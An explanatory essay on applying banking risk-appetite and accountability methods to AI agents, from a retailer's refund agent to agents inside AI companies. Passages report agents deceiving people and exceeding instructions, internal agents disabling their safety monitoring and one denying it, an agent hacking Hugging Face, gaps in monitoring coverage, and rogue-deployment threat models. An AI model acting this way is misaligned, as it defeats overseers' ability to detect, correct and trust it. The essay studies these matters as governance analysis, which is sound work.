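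The FCA's statement on agents followed on 24 November. The firm and its senior managers remain responsible for a system whether they built it or bought it (Albu, 2026, *FCA sets out expectations for agentic AI in financial services*). Firms must be able to show that they understand how much autonomy a system has, what risks it creates, and which controls it needs in real time and under stress. They should also prepare for customers who use their own agents. A bank would need to establish that it was dealing with an agent, what the customer had allowed the agent to do, and who would bear the loss if the agent made a payment by mistake.

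### When nobody approves each decision

The most difficult question is what happens "when the human in the loop disappears", as the law firm Slaughter and May puts it in *What the Mills Review says about AI in financial services*. The question comes from the Mills Review, a 2026 study for the FCA of how AI could change retail finance by 2030.

The Review describes five levels of autonomy, named after the person's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer. Feng and colleagues used the same names but defined them differently. At the Review's consultant level, the AI recommends and a person decides, whereas on Feng and colleagues' scale a consultant advises an agent that is already doing the work. The retailer's refund agent is at the approver level on their scale, but its smaller payments are at the Review's observer level because it makes them within agreed limits while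 people monitor the results.

The Review found that accountability becomes harder to demonstrate as autonomy approaches the observer level. Firms and individuals still answer for the outcome even when parts of a model's behaviour "sit outside their direct control". It also recommended that the FCA develop its own AI only as far as the consultant and approver levels, so that human staff keep responsibility for key decisions. The Review seems more cautious about a regulator's agents than about regulated firms' agents, perhaps because a regulator's decisions are harder to appeal or reverse.

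The Mills Review didn't propose changing the Senior Managers Regime, but the law firm A&O Shearman, in *Report issued by the Mills Review*, expects the FCA to clarify how the regime applies to autonomous AI. CMS, another law firm, says firms can't use a system's complexity as a defence.

It is fair to hold a manager responsible for a payment that no person approved, because the manager can still decide which claims the agent handles, how much it can pay and when it stops. If the agent pays a false claim, the manager should be judged on whether they had good reasons for those settings. The evidence that they took reasonable steps therefore consists of dated records of their decisions and the reasons for them, such as the test results that supported the $500 cap, and a record of when staff last practised stopping the agent.

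Naming an owner for an agent works only if that person has enough power over it. If the retailer named a refund clerk, the clerk would take the blame for a model, a cap and a budget that other people had chosen. Naming the chief executive as the owner of every agent would be no better, because the chief executive couldn't know much about any of them.

### Names for one agent

The US retailer isn't subject to the British regime, but it can borrow the idea. A first version of the responsibility table for its refund agent might look like this:

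| Role | Person | What they do | What they can't do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owner | Refund manager | Decides which claims the agent handles; answers for its results | Change its limits |
| Limit-setter | Finance chief | Sets the cap and the daily limit; decides on waivers | Receive a bonus based on the agent's savings |
| People who can stop it | Duty engineer or any refund clerk | Withdraw its access to the payment system without asking anyone | Raise a limit or add a permission |
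| Auditor | Outside accountant, with a software engineer | Tests the limits and reports to the directors | Design or approve the limits |

Any clerk can stop the agent because a mistaken stop does little harm, and a clerk who sees something odd at midnight shouldn't have to find a manager first. For an agent whose sudden stop could do damage, such as the one that moved customer records, the retailer should give this power to fewer people and train them.

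If the refund manager's bonus depends only on wages saved, the manager gains from giving the agent more claims and loses nothing when the error rate rises. The retailer could subtract wrong payments from the savings before it calculates the bonus. It shouldn't cut the bonus after every breach, because that would reward the manager for hiding one. It would be more sensible to make a large cut only when the manager reports a breach late.

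### A model update on Monday night

The retailer can test the table by imagining that the supplier replaces the model behind the refund agent on a Monday night. The new version is friendlier to customers and often accepts damage claims without asking for a photograph. The share of claims the agent wrongly pays rises from at most 0.1 per cent to 1 per cent.

The agent decides about 548 claims a day and now makes five or six wrong payments among them. At the average of $45 each, these cost about $250 a day and hardly affect the daily total of $25,000, so the agent stays far below its early-warning level of $32,000. The clerk's weekly sample of 100 payments has a 37 per cent chance of containing no wrong payments. But 1 per cent of 200,000 claims is 2,000 wrong payments a year. At the $500 the retailer assumes for each, they could cost $1 million, ten times the agent's share of the board's tolerance.

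Nobody in the table has to notice the update. The refund manager hasn't changed anything and the finance chief has no breach to deal with. A clerk could stop the agent but has no reason to, and the auditor may not come for months. The table looked complete until an event tested it, and it needs another row:

| Role | Person | What they do | What they can't do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change-watcher | Engineer outside the refund team | Reads the supplier's notices; compares the agent's version and behaviour with the approved ones every night | Approve a new version |

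A supplier may change how a model behaves without changing its version number, so the engineer can also keep 200 old claims whose correct decisions are known, including some fraudulent ones, and have software run a test copy of the agent on them every night. The agent may decide a few claims differently from one night to the next, so the engineer needs to know how many decisions usually change.

With this check in place, the software detects at 1 a.m. on Tuesday that the agent has approved 14 claims it used to question. The software automatically withdraws the agent's permission to pay, so the agent can only recommend payments to clerks. The agent has made few payments since the update, and staff can still cancel them because each refund is held for a day.

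In the morning the engineer tells the refund manager, who asks the supplier for the old version. If the supplier has withdrawn it, the manager can change the agent's instructions so that it asks for a photograph. Four clerks then spend a day comparing the revised agent's decisions with the right ones on 1,000 past claims, and find no wrong payments. By the 3/n rule, the upper bound on its error rate is 0.3 per cent, or 600 wrong payments a year. The finance chief sets a temporary cap of $150:

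600 wrong payments × $150 = $90,000

This is within the agent's $100,000. The cap can return to $500 when the clerks have checked another 2,000 claims without finding an error.

The retailer should also ask the supplier to announce changes in advance and keep each old version available for a month, though a small customer may not get those terms. A notice that the new model performs better overall doesn't show that it handles refunds better, just as SABIS's confidence didn't show that TSB's system was ready. A contract might let the retailer recover some of its losses, but its own customers will still hold it responsible.

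### Proof that the limits bind

An auditor's job is to find out whether the limits stop the agent, and an auditor can't do that by reading a document that describes them. Knight Capital's controls had passed a review the year before they failed. The following table lists some better evidence for the refund agent.

| Managers' claim | Weak proof | Stronger proof |
|---|---|---|
| The agent can't pay more than $500 an order | The written policy | The auditor submits large and split claims to a test copy, and the payment system blocks them |
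| It stops at $40,000 a day | A screenshot of the setting | The auditor adds up each day's payments from bank records |
| Staff report every breach | The list of reported breaches | The auditor searches the payment records for breaches and finds a report for each |
| Only the finance chief can raise a limit | A list of approved changes | The auditor lists every account with permission to change limits and tries to make a change from another |
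| Staff can stop the agent quickly | The written procedure | The auditor calls an unannounced drill and times the last payment |
| The agent passed its tests | The test report | The model, instructions and tools in the report match those in use |

The auditor should start from the payment records when looking for breaches, because the list of reported breaches leaves out any that staff failed to report. Bank records are also useful, because any refunds the payment system misses when it calculates the daily total will be missing from its own log too. Some payments may appear in the bank records a day late, so the auditor has to match them to the day the agent approved them.

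Auditing an agent is easier than auditing staff in one respect, because the retailer should have a record of every payment the agent makes, and a simple program can check all 200,000 against the cap. The auditor still needs to sample decisions made by people. Suppose the auditor examines 60 randomly chosen changes to agents' limits and permissions and finds a genuine approval for each. By the 3/n rule, up to about 5 per cent of all such changes might still lack one. That may be acceptable for small changes, but the auditor should examine every increase in a cap.

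If a limit has never stopped the agent, the auditor needs to find out why. The agent may have behaved well, or the limit may be as loose as Merrill Lynch's. Testing the limit with a simulated fault would help the auditor tell which. The auditor should also ask the firm for an example of a decision that a limit changed, such as the finance chief's refusal to raise a cap. A firm that can't give one after several years may have set its limits to fit what managers already wanted to do.

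The 2013 Principles also ask auditors to assess how a firm measures risk and whether its risk appetite affects pay. At the retailer, auditors would check whether the clerk who samples payments recognises false claims, and compare the refund manager's last bonus with the losses and breaches in the same period. The Financial Stability Board tells auditors to consider whether they need outside expertise. An accountant can trace payments but may not know how to make an agent split a claim or act through another agent.

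Some auditors will want to use an AI model to read the agent's records. This could save a lot of time, but the auditor should first test the model on claims that people have already judged, as with any model that checks another. The model also shouldn't be able to change the records it is checking.

The directors should receive the auditor's findings directly, along with the name of the person responsible for each repair and its deadline. At the deadline, the auditor should repeat the failed test instead of asking the manager whether the problem is fixed. If the problem remains, the directors should ask the manager to explain it to them in person, which Commonwealth Bank's audit committee didn't do firmly enough.

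## Bounding agents that work inside AI companies

The retailer's agents can lose its money or its customers' data. At a company that develops AI, agents write the software that trains the next model, run experiments and help test whether that model is safe. Some of these agents run on an unreleased model, so nobody outside the company has had a chance to find its faults. If such an agent damaged a safety test without anyone noticing, the harm could reach everyone who later used the next model.

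In early 2026, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, studied whether agents inside AI companies could start a "rogue deployment", a set of agents running without people's knowledge or permission. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models (METR, *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, 2026). According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), agents inside these companies plausibly had both the ability and the motive to start a small rogue deployment. They couldn't have hidden a large one from an active investigation, or kept it running if the company made a serious effort to shut it down.

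Agents routinely deceived people or exceeded their instructions in order to finish hard tasks, or to look as if they had. Outside artificial scenarios, METR knew of no agent that had done something egregious to gain long-term power. But it expected more robust rogue deployments to become substantially more plausible within months, and the companies have trained stronger models since.

The directors of an AI company must therefore decide how much of this risk to accept. Most companies have approached the question indirectly, through *safety frameworks*, which are published policies that specify the safeguards triggered by particular model capabilities.

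### Why a capability threshold is not a risk tolerance

A company writing a framework first describes a *capability threshold*, an ability a model might gain that would make it much more dangerous. It then evaluates new models to see whether they have reached the threshold. If one has, the company must put certain safeguards in place before releasing the model or, for the most dangerous capabilities, while still developing it.

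OpenAI went through these steps in 2026 with its model Astra. Its Preparedness Framework has a "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity, which a model meets if, with the right tools and access, it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced that Astra was the first model to meet this threshold and that it needed stronger safeguards. By 17 November, OpenAI had published the *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), the safety report for a later version of Astra.

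The threshold specified when OpenAI should strengthen its safeguards, but not how much harm would be acceptable once they were in place.

The difference matters most for agents that a company uses heavily. Suppose two AI companies run the same model, which has passed a threshold for being able to sabotage research, and both have installed the monitor that their frameworks require. One gives its agents 10,000 tasks a month and the other gives them 10 million. If one task in a million includes a serious attempt at sabotage and the monitor misses one attempt in ten, the first company will miss an attempt about once in 83 years and the second will miss 12 a year, even though both comply with their frameworks.

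Thresholds are still useful because finding out whether a model *can* do something takes far fewer trials than showing that it rarely tries. By the 3/n rule, a company would need 3 million test tasks without a single attempt to support a rate of one in a million, and even that result could be worthless if the model recognised the tests. A threshold also commits the company to a response before it has a new model that it is eager to sell.

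The April 2025 version of OpenAI's framework sets only part of a risk tolerance. It defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. It requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of such harm, but doesn't specify what probability would be low enough. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* of May 2025 had a similar gap. If the company couldn't install a required safeguard immediately, it promised to reduce the risk to "acceptable levels" in the meantime.

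### Twelve frameworks, 65 criteria

In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (December 2025), Stelling, Murray and colleagues scored the frameworks of twelve AI companies against 65 weighted criteria, which they adapted from risk management in industries such as nuclear power, aviation and finance. For each criterion they recorded a score, the supporting passage and a suggested improvement.

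Anthropic had the highest overall score, 34 per cent, and Cohere the lowest, 8 per cent. The median was 18 per cent. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 54 per cent.

| Part of the framework | Median score | Score from copying the best company on each criterion |
|---|---|---|
| Identifying risks | 16% | 47% |
| Analysing and evaluating risks | 17% | 39% |
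| Reducing risks | 21% | 54% |
| Governance | 20% | 75% |

Setting a risk tolerance belongs to the second row, where the best practices combined produced the lowest score. Every company scored below 25 per cent on it. Many thresholds were defined with words such as "severe" or "acceptable" and no measurable condition, like the retailer's "low appetite for AI risk".

Stelling and colleagues argue that a company should state its risk tolerance. A company that doesn't state one still decides how much risk is acceptable when it chooses its safeguards, but outsiders can't see that decision well enough to question it. A stated tolerance also makes it obvious when a company later weakens its standards. Stelling and colleagues want companies to link the tolerance to measurements of the risk and of how well the safeguards work. If the risk reaches a certain level, the safeguards have to reach a matching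 level of effectiveness, and the company should pause if they can't.

Some governance improvements need no new science. Banks have had dedicated executive risk officers and involved internal auditors for years, but the median score for having such an officer was zero, and seven of the twelve companies scored zero for involving internal auditors.

The scores measure what companies have written down, and a company may do more or less than that in practice. The researchers judged whether a commitment was present rather than how good it was, and they acknowledge that scoring involves subjective judgement. Most of them worked at SaferAI, and the benchmark came from SaferAI's own earlier proposal, so a company that preferred a different approach to risk would score lower. The low scores on tolerance are harder to dismiss on these grounds, since anyone can check whether a framework contains a number.

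### Three companies on four points

The table compares the version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* that took effect on 8 July 2026 with OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework of September 2025.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents used internally | Regular Risk Reports cover internal models that pose significantly more risk than earlier ones, including any doing large-scale, fully autonomous research | Evaluations cover significant internal agents if they are a substantial advance in capability | The company reviews safety before large-scale internal use of models that reach certain thresholds for AI research |
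| Who decides | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Senior leaders, advised by an internal Safety Advisory Group; a board committee oversees them | Internal councils |
| After a model crosses a threshold | The company analyses the remaining risk and explains whether the benefits justify it | "High" requires safeguards before release; "Critical" also requires them during development | The company draws up a response plan, which may include a pause |
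| Changes to the text | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer propose them; the board approves them | The company may relax its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards | The company revises the text itself, and did so twice in 2025 |

All three therefore cover internal agents in some form, which improves on frameworks that apply only when a company releases a model. Anthropic's text is the most specific about timing, requiring the company to publish a Risk Report every three to six months. If the company decides between reports that an internal model poses significantly more risk than any it has publicly analysed, it must publish an analysis within 30 days.

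Anthropic also has a threshold that depends on more than capability. It applies to AI systems that people rely on heavily and that have extensive access to sensitive assets and a moderate capacity for independent action and subterfuge. Anthropic expects the threshold to apply first inside large AI companies, where agents could influence their successors' training and the evidence about their safety. A company could stay below such a threshold by restricting what its agents can access, as the retailer did when it let an agent read orders but not make payments.

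Once a system passes that threshold, the policy recommends that its developer make a strong argument that the system won't carry out sabotage leading to "irreversibly and substantially higher odds" of a global catastrophe. This is closer to a risk tolerance than a list of capabilities would be. But "substantially" could mean 0.1 percentage points or 10, and the company's own employees judge the argument.

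Anthropic's chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer are also less independent because they can propose changes to the policy they apply, whereas the retailer's refund manager can't change the agent's limits. The two officers decide whether a risk assessment is good enough and approve the plans that follow from it. The board has to approve any changes to the policy, after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which has no financial stake in the company and helps choose its directors.

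### Revisions and their critics

Anthropic's current policy dates from a February 2026 rewrite. The earlier policy committed the company to reducing the risk from its own models to acceptable levels, whatever other developers did. The new one separates what Anthropic plans to do on its own from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and the company no longer promises to follow the industry-wide recommendations if other developers don't.

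The company's reason is that the danger to society depends on what every developer does. If a careful developer paused while others continued, those with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful developer would lose its ability to do safety research and advance the public benefit. Anthropic said it had learned about the policy's shortcomings and benefits in more than two years of using it.

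Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, replied that the rewrite broke promises people had relied on in making important decisions. He described flexibility as the new policy's basic design principle. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, from the AI governance research centre GovAI, was more favourable. It favoured honesty about constraints over commitments a company wouldn't keep, and it welcomed the new Risk Reports, though they still rely largely on what the company reports about itself. It also raised the concern that other companies would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

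Anthropic may be right that pausing alone would achieve little, but any developer can make the same argument about any rival. OpenAI's framework also allows for adjustment if a rival releases a dangerous system, and Google DeepMind said in the February 2025 version of its framework that its adoption of the measures might depend on whether others adopted similar ones. If each company bases its safeguards on the others', safeguards can become weaker across all of them even if no company chooses a higher level of risk.

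The new policy partly guards against this. If a decision to go ahead relies heavily on a comparison with competitors, the board and the Trust must explicitly approve the Risk Report. Anthropic also promises to delay development as needed if it has a highly capable model, has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, and can't yet make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. In April the company gave the Trust the power to request outside reviews of Risk Reports and approve the reviewers, which partly addresses the concern about self-reporting.

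Smaller revisions can matter as much as a rewrite. In October 2024 Anthropic published a list of cases in which it hadn't fully met its own requirements. One set of evaluations was three days late, and the company responded by extending the interval between evaluations from three months to six. The extra time may well prevent rushed, lower-quality tests, as the company explained, but the change also loosened a requirement it had failed to meet.

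In May 2025 Anthropic narrowed its security standard for more dangerous models so that it no longer had to protect against sophisticated insiders. Eight days later the company applied the standard to a model for the first time. It called the revision minor. Silicon Valley Bank's revised assumption about its depositors is a reason to ask for an independent review when a measure changes just before it starts to constrain the organisation, though the timing doesn't prove that Anthropic was avoiding a breach.

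The threshold for AI research has changed too. Until February 2026, one was the ability to fully automate entry-level AI research. On 10 February, the company said its latest model, Claude Opus 4.6, hadn't crossed the threshold for more demanding safeguards, but that confidently ruling this out was becoming difficult and required subjective judgements. The rewritten policy took effect two weeks later.

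In the July text, the research threshold is met if models could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at up to five times the cost, or if automation has plausibly helped to double the pace of AI progress. This is a much higher bar than entry-level work. The separate sabotage threshold covers some of the same danger at a lower level of capability. But without a stated tolerance, anyone who wanted to know whether Anthropic now tolerates more risk would have to compare two differently designed documents instead of two numbers.

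### What the law requires

The European Union's AI Act places duties on developers of general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk", meaning the risk of large-scale harm from the most capable models. A developer can show that it complies by signing the code of practice that the EU published in July 2025. Signatories must give the EU's AI Office a framework that meets the code's requirements.

The code comes closer than the companies' own texts to requiring a tolerance. For each systemic risk, a signatory must set *acceptance criteria*, explain why they are appropriate and use them to decide whether to go ahead. The criteria must include measurable levels, called tiers, and the signatory must leave a safety margin. If it finds that a risk is unacceptable, or soon will be, it must reduce the risk before continuing.

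However, companies must define these tiers by what a model can do, while estimates of risk are optional. A developer could therefore satisfy the code by listing capability thresholds and explaining in writing why the risk below each one is acceptable. It would have to defend that explanation to a public authority, which a voluntary framework does not require.

The code also asks companies for something like banking's three lines of defence. For example, the executive who monitors a risk must not also run the research or product work that creates it. But the AI Act mainly regulates models that companies place on the European market, so the code may have less force for an agent used only inside the company that developed it.

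California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires large developers of the most advanced models to publish and follow a framework. The framework must describe how the company assesses and manages catastrophic risk from using its models internally, including the risk that a model gets around the controls on it. The company must also send the state's emergency services office a summary of its assessments of that risk, by default every three months. If the company materially changes its framework, it has 30 days to publish the new text and its reasons for the change.

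SB 53 defines a catastrophe as a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion of damage. Like OpenAI's definition of severe harm, this sets a threshold for the size of a loss but no maximum acceptable probability. The law doesn't require companies to set one either.

A company that breaks its own framework can be fined up to $1 million per violation, but Stelling and colleagues point out that it is legally unclear what would count as a violation. The penalty may also discourage companies from making precise commitments. If a framework promised that people would review 99 per cent of an agent's risky actions, a court could find that the company had reviewed only 95 per cent, but it would be much harder to show that the company had broken a promise to review them "as appropriate".

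### Monitoring internal agents in 2026

Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI shares some alignment problems* recounts that in July 2026 OpenAI withdrew an unreleased model from internal use after seeing unwanted behaviour, and later restored it. The same month, one of OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published in August, cited that incident and early evidence about Astra as signs of growing risk, and described how new safeguards would guide the pace of development.

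Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told the journalist Alex Heath that the company had paused Astra's training for two weeks and put a larger training run on hold. The reason given in the interview, which Mowshowitz quotes, was that unreleased models were showing "various degrees of misalignment", meaning behaviour that conflicts with what their developers intended.

An AI company that pauses loses time to its rivals, so these decisions are better evidence of caution than a policy document would be. They also show a weakness in OpenAI's policy, the Preparedness Framework. Its thresholds cover biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity and AI that improves itself, but not how much misalignment in an internal agent should stop a training run. OpenAI's leaders therefore had to decide during the incident, as managers at Credit Suisse did with Archegos. OpenAI wrote that upcoming models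 needed an approach that went beyond the current framework.

OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* followed in September, with six reports on concerning behaviour from the previous six months. These reports are the closest equivalent, under any of the three companies' policies, to a bank's public record of breaches. But they cover only incidents that OpenAI chose to disclose, so readers can't use them to work out how often agents misbehave or whether the rate is within a limit. In October, ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) covered a further disclosure by OpenAI that internal agents had weakened safety monitoring while carrying out tasks and that one had then denied it.

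OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (29 October 2026) describes a layered monitoring system. Probes check a model's internal signals for warning signs, and another model reviews the agent's work. An investigative agent and then a further automated stage examine suspicious cases. People then respond, aiming to intervene before an incident grows. The layers give the company several chances to catch a problem, but fewer than their number suggests if the reviewing models share the agent's blind spots.

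A week earlier, *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (Rein and Kaufman, 2026) had reported on an outside examination of this system. One researcher from METR and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit, spent three weeks in July and August testing how much of the agents' activity OpenAI monitored and whether an agent could in principle disable or undermine the monitoring. They could read OpenAI's internal code and the monitor's settings, and they interviewed about a dozen staff.

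They found gaps in both respects. For anyone setting limits, the most important gap is that OpenAI wasn't monitoring reinforcement learning runs, in which a model learns by trial and error, when the testing began. *Agents could have slipped past the OpenAI monitoring system* (Constantin, 2026) reports the researchers' estimate that 75 to 94 per cent of agent activity by the strongest models was eligible for monitoring. For OpenAI's internal coding agents, the figure was 99.2 per cent. A fault left about a tenth of that eligible coding activity unmonitored between May and July. Staff had already found the fault, and they fixed it during the review.

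These figures would be useful to a board. If directors had set a 5 per cent limit on unmonitored activity, the company would have breached it, because the estimate implies that at least 6 per cent, and perhaps as much as 25 per cent, escaped review. The estimate is also too uncertain to enforce such a limit. The 99.2 per cent figure is more precise but could reassure people too much, because it counts activity that the monitor was supposed to review, and a tenth of that went unreviewed for weeks.

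Coverage also doesn't measure how often the monitor detects a problem in what it reviews. OpenAI says it tests its monitors on recorded incidents and simulated attacks, much as the retailer could test its clerk with invented claims.

According to Constantin, OpenAI told the researchers that it had fixed every flaw affecting its live safeguards, but they haven't checked the repairs. A week after the review came out, OpenAI reported that it now monitors every reinforcement learning run and every evaluation of models at least as capable as GPT-6 Astra. The review covers the system as it stood on 21 July, so it can't show how well the current one works. But in three weeks, two outsiders with good access found gaps that were not apparent from the company's published framework.

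OpenAI is unlikely to be the only company with such gaps. In METR's study of the four companies, monitoring systems caught many instances of harmful behaviour but varied in quality. One METR researcher spent several weeks inside Anthropic testing its monitors and found weaknesses, although METR judged that it would have been very hard for the models of the time to exploit them without being caught.

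Monitoring may also become less effective even if its coverage stays the same. Monitors often rely on the reasoning an agent writes out as it works. On 2 December, the UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reported that several properties that make AI systems monitorable were weakening in the institute's tests of unreleased models. A company that set a limit on unmonitored activity this year would need to check, with each new model, that its monitoring of the remaining activity still catches as much as before.

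### One company from statement to accountable person

Anthropic publishes the most detail about governance, so it is a good case for checking how much of a bank's chain an AI company has in place.

| Link | What the policy makes public | What is missing or unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Statement of tolerable harm | A general description of catastrophic risk; a judgement in each Risk Report on whether benefits justify the risks | The policy sets no maximum harm or probability |
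| Limits | Thresholds for stronger safeguards | The policy sets no limits on one agent's access, number of tasks or unmonitored activity; outsiders can't tell from it whether staff use such limits |
| Breach record | Noteworthy departures from the safeguards described in the previous Risk Report | The board gets quarterly updates on staff reports of noncompliance, but publication is optional |
| Accountable person | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer, with their duties | The policy doesn't say whether their pay depends on staying within it |

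The first row is weaker than it may look. Anthropic said in February that Risk Reports would quantify risk across its deployed models. A bank would call that a risk profile. Without a risk appetite to compare it with, readers can see whether the estimate has risen since the last report but not whether it is too high.

The last row is the strongest. The Responsible Scaling Officer's written duties include approving relevant development and deployment decisions and making sure the policy has enough resources. Staff can report suspected violations anonymously, and can send reports about the officer to a board member. About once a year, an outside reviewer checks whether the company followed its main procedures, but doesn't judge whether the resulting decisions were safe. No public authority approves the officer's appointment, whereas British regulators approve the appointment of senior managers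 at banks.

Suppose one of Anthropic's agents is preparing data for a new model and opens the answers to a safety test, which its task doesn't require. The company plans to log all its critical development work and have AI search the logs for problems, which it calls "eyes on everything". If the search finds the incident, staff can remove the agent's access and retest the model. The Responsible Scaling Officer is accountable for how the company carries out its policy. If the incident leads to a noteworthy change in safeguards, the next Risk Report should mention the change, perhaps several months later.

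A reader of that report might learn what had happened and who was responsible, but couldn't tell whether Anthropic had exceeded the risk it was willing to take. The company could partly fix this by publishing a monthly limit on the share of its agents' work on training and safety tests that may go unmonitored, and letting an outside reviewer measure the actual share. This wouldn't require estimating the odds of a catastrophe.

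## Judging how far the banking method carries over

Many arguments for explicit risk limits are based on failures at banks that lacked them or ignored them, as Credit Suisse did with Archegos. These failures can't show that the method works, because some banks with good limits may have failed too, and some with poor limits survived. Finding out whether it does requires comparing many banks.

### Did it make banks safer?

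Ellul and Yerramilli (2012), in *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk*, studied 72 listed US bank holding companies, which held 78 per cent of the US banking system's assets at the end of 2007. For each year from 1994 to 2009, they combined six facts about each company into a risk management index. Four concerned the chief risk officer: whether the company had one, whether the officer was an executive, whether the officer was among the five best-paid executives, and how the officer's pay compared with the chief executive's. The other two were whether an independent member of the board's risk committee had worked in finance, and whether the committee met more often than average. The researchers set the weights using a statistical technique, principal component analysis, so they didn't have to decide which fact mattered most.

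Their main measure of danger was *tail risk*, the average fall in a company's share price on the worst 5 per cent of days in a year. Across the sample it was 4.7 per cent. An index one standard deviation higher, enough to put an average company ahead of roughly five in six of the others, was associated with 5 to 13 per cent lower tail risk the next year, depending on the method. An average fall of 4.7 per cent would become 4.1 to 4.4 per cent. Companies with a high index before the crisis also had fewer bad loans and higher profits during it.

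The link may not be causal, because a cautious bank might both hire a powerful risk officer and avoid dangerous loans. Ellul and Yerramilli found that the banks with the worst losses in Russia's 1998 financial crisis didn't strengthen their controls afterwards more than other banks did, which suggests that a bank's attitude to risk is fairly fixed and shapes both its controls and its lending. The link remained when they compared each bank with itself in other years, which removes permanent differences between banks. But a bank that became more cautious in a particular year could still have changed its controls and its lending together. The researchers concluded that such shifts couldn't explain the whole result, and that it was very difficult to separate the effect of controls from the effect of a bank's attitude to risk.

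The index also contains nothing about risk appetite statements or limits. It is evidence for giving the person who checks risk some seniority, but that is only part of what the retailer would copy.

The Dodd-Frank Act, the main US banking reform after the crisis, allowed a better test. It required listed banks with at least $10 billion of assets to have a board risk committee, and those with at least $50 billion to have a chief risk officer as well. In *Causal Impact of Risk Oversight Functions on Bank Risk*, Balasubramanyan, Daniel and colleagues (2019) compared banks that had to change with banks that already complied, and banks just above each threshold with banks just below it. They found that neither the committee nor the officer reduced risk. Risk fell after the law passed, but they couldn't trace the fall to either requirement.

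This contradicts the earlier study less than it seems to, because Balasubramanyan and colleagues measured whether a bank had a risk officer, while Ellul and Yerramilli measured how much standing the officer had. A bank can comply with the law by appointing a risk officer who has no power.

Stulz, Tompkins and colleagues (2026), in *Why Do Bank Boards Have Risk Committees?*, also found no fall in risk at banks that Dodd-Frank forced to set up a risk committee. Banks that had chosen to have one before the law had lower tail risk, especially if its members had more expertise, but their share prices were more volatile overall. These banks may also have differed from the others in ways the researchers couldn't observe.

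Appointing a risk officer might even backfire. In *The Hazards of Expert Control*, Dobbin and colleagues (2017) observed that banks' holdings of new and untested derivatives soared after many banks appointed chief risk officers. They suggest that the officers came in aiming to maximise profit per unit of risk, and that derivatives suited this aim. Kim Pernell, one of the researchers, also suggests in a University of Toronto article that other managers became less careful because they thought someone else was handling the risk. The retailer's refund manager could do the same once an engineer is watching for model updates.

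There is less research on risk appetite itself. *Risk governance*, a study from Cranfield University, found that US bank holding companies whose boards adopted risk appetite practices performed better and had lower tail risk. This is the most direct support for the method, although well-run companies may have been more likely to adopt the practices in the first place.

The practices may also not have reached far inside banks. In the 2014 survey by IACPM and PwC, 60 per cent of institutions rated their framework "leading" or "highly developed" for the firm as a whole, but 60 per cent rated it less than adequate in their lower-level business lines. Sixty-five per cent named bringing risk appetite into decisions as a challenge. Respondents were typically responsible for the frameworks themselves, and nobody checked their answers, so the true position was probably worse. This is discouraging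 for organisations applying the method to agents, which work at the level where banks had made the least progress.

### Power's objection

Michael Power, an accounting professor at the London School of Economics, thinks both the idea of risk appetite and the way banks applied it were flawed. In *The risk management of nothing* (2009), he argued that an "impoverished conception" of risk appetite was part of the intellectual failure behind the financial crisis.

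According to Eight to Late's *The illusion of enterprise risk management* (2012), a blog review of the essay, he compared the usual method to a thermostat. The board sets a target, staff measure the risk, and managers correct any difference. This assumes that a firm has a single risk appetite, as a person might. In practice, directors, traders and risk staff disagree about which risks are acceptable and change their minds as events unfold, and setting a single figure makes their disagreement harder to see without resolving it.

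Power's second complaint is about what he called the "logic of the audit trail". Managers come to prefer controls that leave records an auditor can inspect, and the firm gets better at producing records but not at noticing danger. At the retailer, the refund agent overpaid on split claims for 90 days, but the records showed each payment passing the $500 check, so an auditor who inspected only those records would have approved them.

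He also thought the method treated risks separately when the danger lay in the connections between them. Twenty software agents, each with a properly approved limit, can still fail together because of one shared fault.

Power wanted boards to treat appetite as the outcome of a continuing argument about values as well as measurements. He later told a risk managers' association that boards also need somebody to filter and edit the information they receive, according to Airmic's *Risk appetite of something or nothing?*. His essay makes an argument without testing it, so it can't show how many banks had fallen into this trap. Balasubramanyan and colleagues found that the word "risk" appeared about 170 times in the average bank's annual filing in 2005 and 322 times in 2015. The increase is suggestive, but regulators had asked for some of that text, and writing more about risk doesn't mean a bank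 has more control over it.

Stulz and colleagues found some evidence against Power's view. The chairs of risk committees at 14 banks described questioning managers closely and dealing directly with senior risk staff, though few chairs would describe their own committee as a rubber stamp. The chairs also complained that work required by regulators left them less time for such questioning, which is close to what Power feared.

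Writing for the Institute of International Finance, a trade association of large financial firms, Portilla (2013) conceded in *IIF Response to FSB’s Principles for Effective Risk Appetite Framework* that setting risk appetite is a slow process of dialogue and "learning by doing", and that a good risk culture is fundamental to it. If so, the method helps least at the firms that need it most, because managers who don't already talk honestly about risk will write an empty statement.

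Portilla also pointed out that "appetite" can be the wrong word for operational and reputational risks, and that some institutions preferred "tolerance". A bank accepts some defaults because it wants to lend and earn interest, but no retailer wants wrong refunds. Marshall and colleagues (2018), in *A futility, perversity and jeopardy critique of "risk appetite"*, warn that a dominant metaphor encourages people to accept all the reasoning that comes with it. Here, a manager who hears "appetite" may treat unused room under a limit as something to use up.

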